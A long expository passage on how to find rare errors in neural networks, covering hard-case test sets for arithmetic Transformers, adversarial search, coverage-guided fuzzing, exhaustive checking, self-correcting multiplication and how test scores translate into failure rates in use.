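Quirke and colleagues altered 60 per cent of the training questions for their 46 new networks to include more hard cases. For addition, they took a random question and changed some digits of one number so that those columns added up to 9. If each digit had an even chance of being changed, this would raise the frequency of a carry through all columns of a ten-digit sum from 1 in 2.2 billion to about 1 in 1,600. Training runs used 1 to 4 million questions, so a typical run would include hundreds or thousands of full-length carries, whereas purely random data would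 almost certainly include none.

The method that the accurate addition networks share, outlined earlier, handles cascades of any length within the numbers they accept. It gives each column a provisional carry,

$$T_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the two digits add up to 10 or more}\\ 0 & \text{if they add up to 8 or less}\\ U & \text{if they add up to 9,}\end{cases}$$

where $U$ means "uncertain". To combine a column $X$ with the column $Y$ to its right, the network keeps $X$ unless it is $U$, in which case it takes $Y$. For 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens both give $U$ and the units give 1. Combining the hundreds with the tens leaves $U$, and combining that with the units gives 1, so a carry reaches the thousands. The one-layer network stops after two columns and treats the remaining $U$ as 0.

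Quirke and colleagues ran this method as an ordinary program on a million additions and found no errors. This test adds little, because the method follows the definition of a carry and so is correct for every sum. It is harder to show that a network follows the method exactly. In four networks, they replaced the internal signal for one carry with the signal from another sum, and the answer digit that depended on that carry changed as predicted. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out errors on rare inputs.

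### What the accuracy figure rests on

Quirke and colleagues report 99.999 per cent accuracy for 29 of the 46 networks, based on a million questions for each. For a network that made no errors, they give an upper limit on the error rate of 3.69 in a million. This is higher than the 3 in a million given by the rule of three because they use a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at the upper end.

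The limit applies to the distribution from which the million questions were drawn, which the paper does not state. The questions were probably close to uniformly random, because the one-layer network's error rate of 1.26 per cent is close to the 1.35 per cent we would expect on uniformly random sums. If the test had the same mixture of hard cases as the training data, the method that Quirke and Barez describe would fail on well over 10 per cent of the questions.

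If so, the test contains few of the cases that the special training was meant to fix. A million random ten-digit sums include about 270 with a carry chain of five or more columns, about two with a chain of seven or more, and most likely none with a chain of eight or more. The ten-digit network that made no errors may therefore never have been tested on a long chain. Quirke and colleagues report that their networks solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, in which a carry passes through all ten columns. These few examples show that the networks can handle long chains, but measuring how often they fail would require a separate score on a few thousand random sums with long chains.

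Adding hard cases to the training data didn't always eliminate errors. Five of the seven networks trained only on subtraction made between 487 and 6,672 errors per million, and a 14-digit addition network made 199.

### A random split that a lookup table can pass

Developers often set aside a random 20 per cent of their data for testing. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* ("OOD" is short for "out-of-distribution") shows how little such a test can require of a model. Each column of a decimal sum has two digits and an incoming carry, which gives 200 possible cases. The paper tests a lookup table that records the right result for every case in the training sums and gives no answer for any other. It compares the table's accuracy on a random split of the two-digit sums with its accuracy on splits that hold back every example of some pattern. It also tests a second table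 that treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as equal.

| Sums held back for testing | Lookup table | Table that can swap the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20 per cent | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
| Sums with sustained carries | 0% | 0% |
| Sums seen only in the opposite order | 9.1% | 100% |

The random split is easy because every combination of tens digits and carry occurs in many different sums. Even the least common combinations each occur in 45 of the 10,000 two-digit sums, and the chance that all 45 are held out is about 3 in 10^32. The training part therefore almost always contains all 200 combinations.

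These figures describe a lookup table, which fails on the other splits because they remove the entries it needs. The figures do not show that a trained network would fail in the same way. Passing the random split by using column rules is not a fault, since a program that applies all 200 rules from right to left can add numbers of any length. But the random split does not show whether a network could apply those rules in a new setting.

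The networks in the paper trained on every two-digit sum. They got 92 per cent of those sums right in the original layout, but only 0.08 per cent when the numbers were padded to three digits, as in 049 + 007. Including padded sums in the training raised accuracy on them to 44 per cent but lowered accuracy in the original layout to 59 per cent.

The sum of two two-digit numbers has either 0 or 1 in the hundreds position, so that digit only records a carry. Networks that had learned this still treated the hundreds digit as a carry marker when tested on adding three-digit numbers. Extra training examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy from 0 to between 3 and 5 per cent on three-digit sums without a carry into the thousands. The same amount of ordinary extra data made almost no difference.

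After further repairs, most of a larger network's remaining errors were in the tens digit, and training aimed at those errors raised its accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent. Tests of this kind help a developer choose the next repair because each adds only one new difficulty. They are less relevant to rare errors, since a network that fails on over 99.9 per cent of padded sums would fail on the first few anyone tried. A random test misses this problem only because its pool contains no padded sums.

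### Large carries, similar numbers and round totals

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to add two, three or four random numbers below 1,000. They selected networks that got more than 97 per cent of ordinary test sums right, then tested them on three sets of unusual sums of the same length as the training sums, with the following results.

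| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry from every column | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Numbers with the same hundreds and tens digits | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The drops are modest. Scores above 97 per cent may not reflect a drop, because the selection rule gives only a minimum for ordinary accuracy.

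The difficulty of the first test set depends on how many numbers the network has to add. Every column in these sums must send out the largest possible carry. With two numbers that carry is 1, and about 13 per cent of random pairs qualify. One example is 555 + 777, where each column produces a carry without needing one from the column to its right. About 1 in 175 random sums of three numbers qualify, and 1 in 9,400 of four. A training set of a million four-number sums, the size used in the paper, would contain only about 107 of them. Accuracy falls as the sums become rarer, as we would expect if the networks lacked examples. But adding more numbers is also harder in general, so rarity may not be the only cause.

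For sums of two numbers, totals close to 1,000 are a better test of long carries. If the total is 999, every column adds up to 9 and nothing carries. If it is 1,000, a carry usually passes through all three columns, so every other digit of the answer depends on the units. About 0.5 per cent of random pairs have a total near a multiple of 1,000. If a network gets 2 per cent of these pairs wrong, they raise its error rate on a random test by only one in 10,000.

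The clearest case in the paper is a network that Zhao and colleagues trained to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. It reached perfect accuracy on lists drawn the same way, but scored below 10 per cent on lists with one number of each length, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920. Only one random list in 57,000 is like this, so a random test of 10,000 lists has an 84 per cent chance of containing none, and a training set of 100,000 random lists would include about two. When all four numbers shared their first three digits, the network put the last digits in the right order only about 70 per cent of the time.

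The researchers then built a more balanced training set, with equal numbers of three- and four-digit numbers and many lists of close numbers. The new network had a different fault: it swapped digits between numbers. For example, it might turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. It mixed up digits in 6.63 per cent of lists where sorting by the hundreds digits and sorting by the units digits would give opposite orders, and in 3.61 per cent of lists where both would give the same order. Someone who had studied only the original network would have had little reason to compare these two kinds of list.

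### Failures that nobody thought to test

A structured test finds the failures that its designer had in mind. Before Quirke and colleagues changed their training data, their network answered −000000 when it subtracted a number from itself. Only one in a million random pairs of six-digit numbers has two equal numbers, so a random test could easily miss this error. A test built around long carries or borrows could miss it too. Quirke and colleagues had to know about the error before they could fix it by raising the frequency of such pairs in training to 0.6 per cent.

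A test can also miss errors because it omits the same cases as the training data. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* describes networks that learned to handle 35-digit numbers in multiplication after the researchers added 50 such examples to a training set of 5,000. When the added examples covered only even lengths, the networks learned to handle only those lengths. A developer who built the test with the same generator would see good scores and miss the failures at every odd length.

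Even a well-chosen category contains far more inputs than anyone can test. For example, 2^63 different pairs of 64-bit numbers produce a carry chain through all 64 positions. A network that gets one of these sums right will probably get similar ones right too, but this is an assumption. The trigger circuits in the proofs are built to violate it, because they can fail on one pattern of bits and still get every other sum with the same carries right.

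Testers can combine the two approaches by drawing random examples within each category. For binary sums with a carry chain of at least 30 positions, they can pick a random starting position and set both bits there to 1. In each of the next 29 positions, they give a 1 to one of the two numbers, chosen at random, and a 0 to the other. They then fill the remaining positions with random bits. If a network gets 1,000 such sums right, the rule of three puts its error rate on sums drawn this way below 0.3 per cent.

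Such a test deliberately contains far more hard sums than a uniform random sample would, so its score does not measure the overall error rate. A network that fails on every chain of 30 or more scores 0 per cent on this test but is wrong on only about 3 in 100 million uniformly random 100-bit sums. Testers should therefore report the two scores separately.

### Shared failures and scattered ones

Price and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds failed on different zero-padded multiplications, so averaging the outputs of several networks could remove those errors. But nearly all the networks failed on long carries, and averaging did not help there.

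In the 2026 audit, no two of the faulty 10-bit recognisers were wrong on the same held-out example, so a majority vote among any three of the 150 networks would have been right on every held-out example. In decimal addition, however, voting would reduce accuracy on long carries. Only 5.5 per cent of the 1,121 Neural GPU networks handled more than 9 carries, so a random group of three has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing the two needed for a correct majority.

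A short list of hard cases is a better test than random sampling for a failure that most networks share. A dozen sums with a carry through 20 decimal columns would expose nearly all of the 94 per cent of Neural GPU networks that broke down early, whereas a random test of a million sums would contain no carry of that length. Developers could also use the same list for every new network.

A list of known hard cases is of little use against scattered errors. To find those, the tester has to run a great many inputs through the specific network that will be deployed.

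Developers rarely know in advance which kind of failure they face. They can find out by training several networks with different seeds and comparing the inputs on which each one fails. If those inputs share a feature, such as a long carry, developers can build a structured test around it. If they don't, a structured test is still worth running because it takes little time, but most of the effort should go into testing the final network on as many inputs as possible.

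## Searching for failures and checking every input

Scattered errors differ from one network to the next, so a tester has to look for them in the finished network. The tester can draw more random inputs or *search*, which means using the network's response to each input to choose the next one.

A search needs a score that shows how close the network is to making a mistake. Suppose an addition recogniser computes a number $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and accepts if the number is at least 0. Let $y$ be 1 for inputs it should accept and −1 for inputs it should reject. Then

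$$m(x)=y\,s(x)$$

is the network's *margin* on $x$. A large positive margin means that the network is right with room to spare, and a negative margin means that it is wrong. A tester who samples at random records only whether each answer is right. A tester who searches starts from some input, looks for a small change that lowers the margin, and repeats this until the margin falls below 0.

When inputs are continuous, such as the brightness of pixels, the tester can use calculus to find the change that lowers the margin fastest. Bits can't be changed by small amounts, but the tester can try flipping each one in turn and keep the flip that lowers the margin most. For a pair of 12-bit numbers, each step takes 24 runs of the network, so a search of 100 steps takes 2,400 runs. A flip usually changes the right answer too, so the tester has to work out the new answer each time. This is easy for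 addition but not for tasks where people have to supply the answers.

### When the score gives no signal

This kind of search works if the margin falls gradually as inputs get closer to an error, but in the three-gate addition circuits described earlier it doesn't. The third gate stays off unless the first number equals the chosen pattern, so for any other first number the circuit's score is identical to the correct circuit's. The margins contain no information about where the error is. If a network is wrong on only one bit string, which could be any of them, and its outputs on the others give no hint of which, a search is no more likely to find it than random sampling without replacement.

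A tester who can read the signals inside the circuit can find a trigger with far fewer tests. Suppose a trigger gate recognises one particular string of 193 bits, and its weighted total rises by 1 for every bit that matches. The tester can start from any string, flip each bit once, keep the flips that raise the total, and reach the pattern after 193 flips. Without the total, finding the pattern could take 2^193 tests.

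Units in trained networks usually respond more gradually than threshold gates, so the margin may shrink gradually as inputs approach an error, even when the error covers few inputs. It appears to be unknown whether the margin behaves this way around the scattered errors of the audited recognisers. The audit's narrower pool of near misses only changed the set from which a tester draws at random.

### Errors between two spheres

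The best-known example of a search finding errors that a very large random test missed is in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018). They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space, so each input is a list of 500 numbers. The right answer is known for every input.

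The researchers trained one network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, on 50 million random points. They then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 1.5 in 10 million.

They then searched for errors, starting from a random point on a sphere. They moved the point a small distance in the direction that most increased the network's loss, then rescaled it to put it back on the same sphere, and repeated these two steps up to 1,000 times. Rescaling keeps the right answer the same, because every point on the inner sphere belongs to the same class. The search found errors close to ordinary points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random starting point to the error was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

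A simpler network shows how so many errors can hide from a random test. Its output depends on a weighted sum of squares,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ come from training. The network answers "outer" if the sum is above 1. It is right on every point exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million random ones, although most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another, and its estimates of the error rate range from 10^−11 to 10^−20.

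A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum comes out close to the average coefficient. If that average is about 0.8, the network classifies random points on both spheres correctly. But if one coefficient is 1.2, a point lying along that axis gives a sum of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. A search moves straight towards such points, which random sampling practically never produces. With 2,000 dimensions, even a network of this type that used only 38 per cent of the input coordinates would have an estimated error rate of 10^−14.

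Training the same design on 50 million points instead of a million avoided the errors, because all 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range. But training also introduced errors into a network that Gilmer and colleagues had started with all its coefficients correct. After 1,000 steps the search could find errors in it, even though its average loss on test data kept falling.

### Why the errors are close

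The distances are short because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.045 in 500 dimensions, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call north. On a sphere in three dimensions, a polar cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface starts 98 per cent of the way up from the equator to the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers the same share starts only 10 per cent of the way up, so most points are close to it.

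A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to show that, if errors take up a share $e$ of the inner sphere, their average distance from a random point is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-e)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n=500$ this is 0.10 when 1 per cent of points are errors and 0.23 when 1 in 10 million are. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles their distance. The formula holds for any network, and the 60 networks of three designs that the researchers trained came close to it.

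The argument requires many dimensions. With fewer than 100, the search stopped finding errors as training went on, although some may have remained. The argument is also of little use for a network that gets only one bit string wrong, because a random 25-bit string differs from that string in 12.5 bits on average, the same as from any other string.

Real data fit the formula less well. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set that covers 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7 per cent and an average distance of only 1.3, so its errors were much closer to the images than geometry requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain such errors in practical networks.

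### Searching over hardware instead of inputs

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how far random testing falls short of a search in a more practical setting, in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*. They studied neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, such as the pressure in a heat exchanger. Part of each network runs on a simulated optical processor, which computes with light. A real processor would differ slightly from its design, so the simulation lets 32 properties vary within tolerances, including the alignment of the parts and the blur between neighbouring pixels. A "device" is one setting of all 32 properties plus a fixed set of small random defects.

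The researchers tested how large a network's average error can become on a device that is within tolerance, using 120 networks that covered four physics problems, six training methods and five random seeds. For each network, they measured the error on 1,000 random devices and on the worst device that several search methods could find. The device found by searching always had a larger error than all 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of the first 200 random devices (median 1.79) and 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of all 1,000 (median 1.63).

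These are the average errors, in per cent, of networks that had trained on random devices.

| Problem | Device as designed | Worst of 200 random devices | Searched device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a porous material | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.96 |
| Swirling fluid | 14.4 | 15.0 | 26.1 |
| Fluid in a box with a moving lid | 0.925 | 1.38 | 3.04 |
| Heat exchanger | 0.351 | 0.438 | 1.18 |

For the swirling fluid, the search found a device that nearly doubled the error while staying within the tolerances, even though the tolerances seemed to hardly matter across 200 random devices.

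The search used 16,256 evaluations per network, so part of its advantage could have come from running more evaluations. Roy and colleagues therefore gave random sampling the same budget on 24 of the networks, and the searched device was still 1.21 to 2.26 times as bad as the one sampling selected. On four networks they drew 100,000 random devices, and the ratio was 1.45 to 2.12. Extrapolating from the random errors was also unreliable, since for two of the problems, curves fitted to the worst 1 per cent of random devices implied a maximum below the error the search had already found.

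Following the gradient of the error made the search efficient. For networks trained on random devices, 30 gradient steps were the best single method on three of the four problems. This was possible because the simulated processor is differentiable, so a small change in any property produces a small, computable change in the error. A physical processor doesn't provide these gradients by itself.

The devices found by the search also show why sampling did so badly. For each of the six networks the researchers examined closely, the worst device had the least blur and the lowest contrast that the tolerances allow in all four layers, and its parts were almost perfectly aligned. A random device has a 1 in 100 million chance of having all eight blur and contrast values in the tenth of their ranges nearest these extremes. A tester picking hard cases by hand would probably have chosen the most blurred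 and misaligned devices instead.

The researchers built no devices for this work, and the tolerances are only representative values. The search also adjusted the properties against a single fixed set of random defects. When the researchers tried 20 new sets, the setting found by the search was still at least as bad as the worst of 200 random devices for 116 of the 120 networks. For the other four, the defects mattered about as much as the adjusted properties.

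A search and a random test support different claims. None of the 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one found by search, so devices that bad make up at most 0.37 per cent of those within tolerance. This figure does not measure how large their errors are. The search shows that an error of a certain size is possible, but not how often it occurs. In 11 networks for the heat exchanger, the error in average pressure exceeded 1 per cent for the device found by search but for none of the random devices. An engineer who must keep every device below that limit would not have learned from the random test that some devices exceed it. A search cannot prove that its result is the worst case, because a better search might find a larger error.

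### Coverage-guided fuzzing

When there is no slope to follow towards an error, software testers can also choose inputs by *coverage-guided fuzzing*. They start from a few ordinary inputs, change them at random, and keep the changed inputs that make the program do something new. In a neural network, that may mean switching on a unit that no earlier test has switched on. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods. The methods rest on the assumption that exercising more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. The survey lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

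In a three-gate circuit, ordinary tests would switch on two gates and leave the trigger gate off, so a tester measuring coverage would know that one gate was untested. In a trained network, most units take part in many sums, so a tester can probably switch on all of them without triggering a rare error.

More elaborate measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure that scores a set of tests by how widely the units' outputs vary. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so adding tests can reduce coverage. The measure's inventors avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage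 by up to 10.42 per cent. They also reject the assumption that a more diverse set of tests must have higher coverage, which the inventors had used to show that their measure works.

### Checking every input

For small numbers, a computer can check every input. The table shows how much work this takes for a network that produces sums and for a recogniser, assuming the computer runs a million inputs a second.

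| Bit length | Pairs of numbers | Time | Recogniser inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | 33.6 million | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 2.1 billion | 36 minutes |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 17 seconds | 137 billion | 38 hours |
| 16 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 5.6 × 10^14 | 18 years |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years | 1.6 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^15 years |

Each extra bit multiplies the number of pairs by 4 and the number of recogniser inputs by 8. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could check all pairs for numbers about five bits longer, or all recogniser inputs for numbers about three bits longer. The tester can't halve the work by assuming that the network gives the same answer for *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*, because it may get one right and the other wrong.

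At this speed, running all 150 of the audit's 8-bit recognisers on every possible input would take 84 minutes. That would show whether the 149 that made no errors on held-out inputs are exact.

Knowing how a network works can reduce the number of runs needed for a complete check. The audited recognisers, for example, combine a mismatch score for each proposed bit. Suppose that a larger mismatch at one position never lowers the combined score. If a recogniser accepts the true sum of a pair and rejects every version with one wrong bit, then each wrong bit must raise the mismatch at its position. A proposal with several wrong bits scores at least as high as one of the rejected versions, so the recogniser rejects it too. For a network of this design, these *n* + 2 examples per pair are enough to establish whether it answers all 2^(*n*+1) proposals correctly. A complete check at 12 bits then takes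 235 million runs, or about four minutes, instead of 137 billion.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out that even a complete check covers only one specific program, which may still go wrong on faulty hardware. With neural networks, a different processor may also round numbers differently, which could make a barely correct answer wrong.

### Guarantees from the training method

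For longer numbers, a guarantee has to come from reasoning about the network, as in the proof for the small recurrent network mentioned at the start, or about how it learned. Such proofs are difficult for larger networks. The partial accounts of how trained Transformers add are not yet proofs, and automatic methods can give very loose results. Roy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the error of two of their networks. At normal tolerances, the bound was over 600 million times the largest error they had found. When they shrank all tolerances to 0.5 per cent of normal, it was at most 1.09 times the largest error found.

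*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* proves that a certain way of training leads to exact addition. The training examples are the individual rules of the written method, such as what to do when both bits at a certain position are 1, rather than whole sums. There are four rules for each position, so 10-bit addition takes 40 examples.

The proof encodes the 40 rules as 40 perpendicular directions, so that learning one rule interferes as little as possible with another. At each step of an addition, the network receives a combination of the rules that apply at that moment. For a bit that should be 1, its average output is

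$$w_1+u\,w_0,$$

where $w_1>0$ is the contribution of the rule that applies, and $w_0\le0$ is the contribution of each of the $u$ other rules that would also set this bit. The output is positive as long as $u$ is smaller than $-w_1/w_0$. For addition, this ratio is at least 4 and $u$ is never more than 1. For a bit that should be 0, only the $w_0$ terms remain, so the output isn't positive. The sign of the average output therefore gives the right bit.

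A single network's output varies around this average because its starting weights are random. The method removes the variation by training many networks separately, averaging their outputs, rounding each bit, and feeding the result into the next step. With enough networks, the averaged system adds every possible pair correctly with high probability. The number needed grows with the square of the bit length. The probability is over the random starting weights and doesn't depend on a sample of test inputs.

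This doesn't contradict the proofs about certificates, because the guarantee covers only the networks that this particular training method produces.

The conditions are very different from those of ordinary training. The networks have two layers, and the proof applies in the limit where the hidden layer has infinitely many units. The developer has to know the method of addition, split it into separate rules and encode them as perpendicular directions, whereas a network normally learns from complete sums. Longer numbers require a larger input and new training. The researchers checked the formula for addition numerically on random examples, but the finite networks they trained, with 50,000 hidden units each, performed the simpler task of rearranging bits. A developer who trained finite networks to add in this way would still have to test them.

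### Correcting a network that is usually right

The methods described so far look for errors or try to rule them out. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993) showed that for some tasks one can instead use a program that is right on most inputs to get an answer that is almost certainly right on any input.

Take multiplication modulo $2^n$, where the answer is the last $n$ bits of the product. Suppose a network $P$ does this with an error rate of $e$ on uniformly random pairs, and we want the product of two particular numbers, $x$ and $y$. We pick $x_1$ and $y_1$ at random and set $x_2=x-x_1$ and $y_2=y-y_1$, all modulo $2^n$. Multiplying out the brackets in $(x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)$ gives

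$$xy\equiv x_1y_1+x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_2y_2 \pmod{2^n}.$$

We use the network to compute these four products and add them up ourselves. For example, to find 7 × 5 modulo 16, we might draw $x_1 = 12$ and $y_1 = 9$. Then $x_2$ is 11, because 12 + 11 = 23, which is 7 modulo 16, and $y_2$ is 12, because 9 + 12 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. The four products modulo 16 are 12, 0, 3 and 4. They add up to 19, which is 3 modulo 16. This is correct because 7 × 5 = 35 = 32 + 3.

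Each of the four calls, taken separately, uses a uniformly random pair. If $x_1$ is equally likely to be any number, so is $x-x_1$, whatever $x$ is. Each call therefore goes wrong with probability $e$, and the chance that at least one of the four does is at most $4e$, even though the calls are not independent. This bound holds for every $x$ and $y$, including pairs that the network always gets wrong when given them directly.

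If $e$ is 1 in a million, one run of this procedure is wrong with probability at most 4 in a million. We can repeat it three times with new random numbers and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two runs are, which has a probability of at most

$$3\times(4\times10^{-6})^2\approx4.8\times10^{-11},$$

or about 1 in 21 billion. This takes 12 calls to the network.

The procedure uses a uniform random test to bound the chance of error on every input. Suppose the network has passed a million random tests, so that the 95 per cent upper bound on $e$ is 3 in a million. At that rate, a majority of three runs would be wrong with probability at most 4.3 × 10^−10. Establishing such a low error rate by direct testing would take about 7 billion tests without an error, and those tests would still not show whether the network is right on a particular input. The procedure's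 bound holds whichever products users ask for, because the network always receives random pairs.

Self-correction could have helped with the multiplication networks that failed on simple products padded with zeros. Warmbrand explains that for ordinary multiplication the corrector also has to subtract a few terms, which takes only shifts and additions. With $e$ at 1 per cent, each run is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine runs is wrong at most about once in 89,000 products, for any pair of numbers, including 2 × 2. If $e$ were above 12.5 per cent, the bound of $4e$ would exceed one half, and we could no longer rely on a majority.

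A related procedure estimates whether a program is accurate enough to correct, without needing the correct answers. It draws random numbers and checks that the program's answers are consistent, with $P(x_1,y)+P(x_2,y)$ equal to $P(x_1+x_2,y)$. A program that always answers 0 would pass this check, so a second one tests whether adding 1 to one number raises the product by the other number. In Warmbrand's version for multiplication with remainders, about 5,000 checks of the first kind and 140 of the second are enough to pass a program with an error rate below 1 in 864 and fail one with an error rate above 1 in 16, each with 95 per cent confidence.

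Self-correction is circular for addition. To find 5 + 3, we could draw random numbers $r$ and $s$, have the network compute $(5+r)+(3+s)$, and subtract $r$ and $s$ from its answer. The network would receive a random pair, but we would need two correct additions and two correct subtractions of our own to get one sum. Warmbrand's general condition is that the task must be hard compared with the operations the corrector uses. Multiplication meets this condition because the corrector only has to add and subtract.

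Most tasks lack the structure that makes this possible. The corrector depends on *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer to any question can be easily computed from the answers to a few random ones. Multiplying matrices or polynomials over a finite field has this property, as does raising numbers to a power with a fixed modulus. In *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994) noted that every self-corrector known at the time relied on some form of it, but they left open whether a self-corrector could work without it. Nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising photographs. A uniformly random image is noise, and the labels of several noise images give no information about whether a photograph shows a dog.

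## From a clean test result to a failure rate in use

For most tasks, a developer cannot check every input or correct the network's answers afterwards, so they have to use a test score to estimate how often the network will fail in use. Suppose a network has passed 20,000 independent random tests without an error. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 20,000, or about 150 failures per million uses. A developer who wants at least a 95 per cent chance of no failures in a million uses needs about 58 million clean tests.

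We can also see the problem without a confidence level. Suppose the network fails on exactly one of 1,020,000 inputs, made up of the 20,000 in the test and the million that follow in use. If all the inputs come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the one that fails, so there is a 98 per cent chance that the failure occurs in use.

The gap is wider for language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At 150 failures per million, a billion queries would produce 150,000 failures.

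### When some inputs are more common in use

These figures assume that the test inputs and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. If they don't, inputs that are rare in the test can be common in use. Suppose a network adds six-digit decimal numbers correctly unless a carry travels through all six columns, which happens in 4.5 of every million random sums. An accountant then uses it to check that two parts of a budget add up to a million, as in 372,415 + 627,585. The units add up to 10 and each of the other columns adds up to 9, so the carry travels through all six columns and the network fails. It fails on every split of a million in which the units digits are not both 0, which is nine in ten of them. If one in a thousand of the accountant's sums is a split of a million, the network's error rate in use is about 0.09 per cent, or 200 times its rate on random sums.

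Errors on equal numbers can be much more common in use than in random testing. The rules $a\ge b$ and $a>b$ from the lower bound of György and colleagues differ only when $a=b$, which happens in one in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. But suppose a shop uses a network to check whether a payment $a$ covers a bill $b$, and the network has learned $a>b$ instead of $a\ge b$. If half of all customers pay the exact amount, the network wrongly rejects half of all payments.

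The failure rate in use also depends on how often inputs repeat. If a deterministic network fails on a single pair of 12-bit numbers, its error rate on random pairs is about 6 in 100 million. But a program that submits that pair once a minute gets 1,440 wrong answers a day, while other users may never see one.

A uniform test still limits the error rate in use if we know how uneven the use is. Let $U(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test and $D(x)$ its probability in use. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the test, then

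$$R_D=\sum_{x\in E}D(x)\le c\sum_{x\in E}U(x)=c\,R_U,$$

where $E$ is the failure region. Suppose the most common pair of 12-bit numbers accounts for one use in a thousand. Then $c$ is about 16,800, and a million clean tests bound the error rate in use at only 5 per cent. This is pessimistic, because it allows for every failing input being as common as the most common one. A developer with a record of past inputs can do better by running the network once on each of the most frequent ones, so that the random test only has to cover the rest.

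### Whether tiny failure regions matter

On the statistical view, a failure region matters only to the extent that its inputs occur in use. If a network fails on one sum in a trillion and its users need a billion sums a year, they should expect one error in a thousand years. Removing the failure region may not be worth the effort. György and colleagues, who argue against this view, explain that learning theory supports it because inputs too rare to appear in the training data are also unlikely to appear in a test or in use, provided that all three have the same distribution.

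György and colleagues mainly reply that the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know this distribution. They see a sign of this in how companies develop language models, which is to train a model, find a benchmark on which it does badly, add training data and repeat. They argue that this cycle makes little sense if the goal is good average performance on one distribution, and that developers want systems that work on every reasonable input.

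They also argue that every step has to be right in deductive tasks, such as applying tax law and calculating insurance premiums. Small error rates add up in such tasks. If each step of a calculation independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a calculation of 1,000 steps goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

György and colleagues argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, and that this becomes more pressing as societies let these systems act more freely. They are responding to the objection that existing methods are working, and they accept that larger models and more benchmarks may gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes, or even lead developers to a set of examples that teaches the task exactly. Their argument is good for systems that can do serious harm, but much weaker for drawing up a shopping list, which is another of their examples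 of deduction.

Critics can also object that nobody could verify that a network is exact when it has too many possible inputs to test them all. György and colleagues agree that verification is hard, and suggest formal proofs, studies of the network's internal workings, and searches for inputs that make it fail. They add that a training method can produce an exact network even if nobody can confirm that the network is exact. That is a reason to research such methods, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to rely on a particular network.

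Another option is to leave the deduction to conventional software. In AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, a network guides a search that follows fixed rules. György and colleagues say that poor learning can slow such a system down but can't make it break the rules of deduction. But this approach requires inputs in symbolic form. If a question arrives in ordinary language, a network has to translate it first, and if the translation is wrong, the software may correctly solve the wrong problem. György and colleagues cite a translator for mathematical problems that was right 76 per cent of the time on problems like those in its training and 46 per cent of the time on others.

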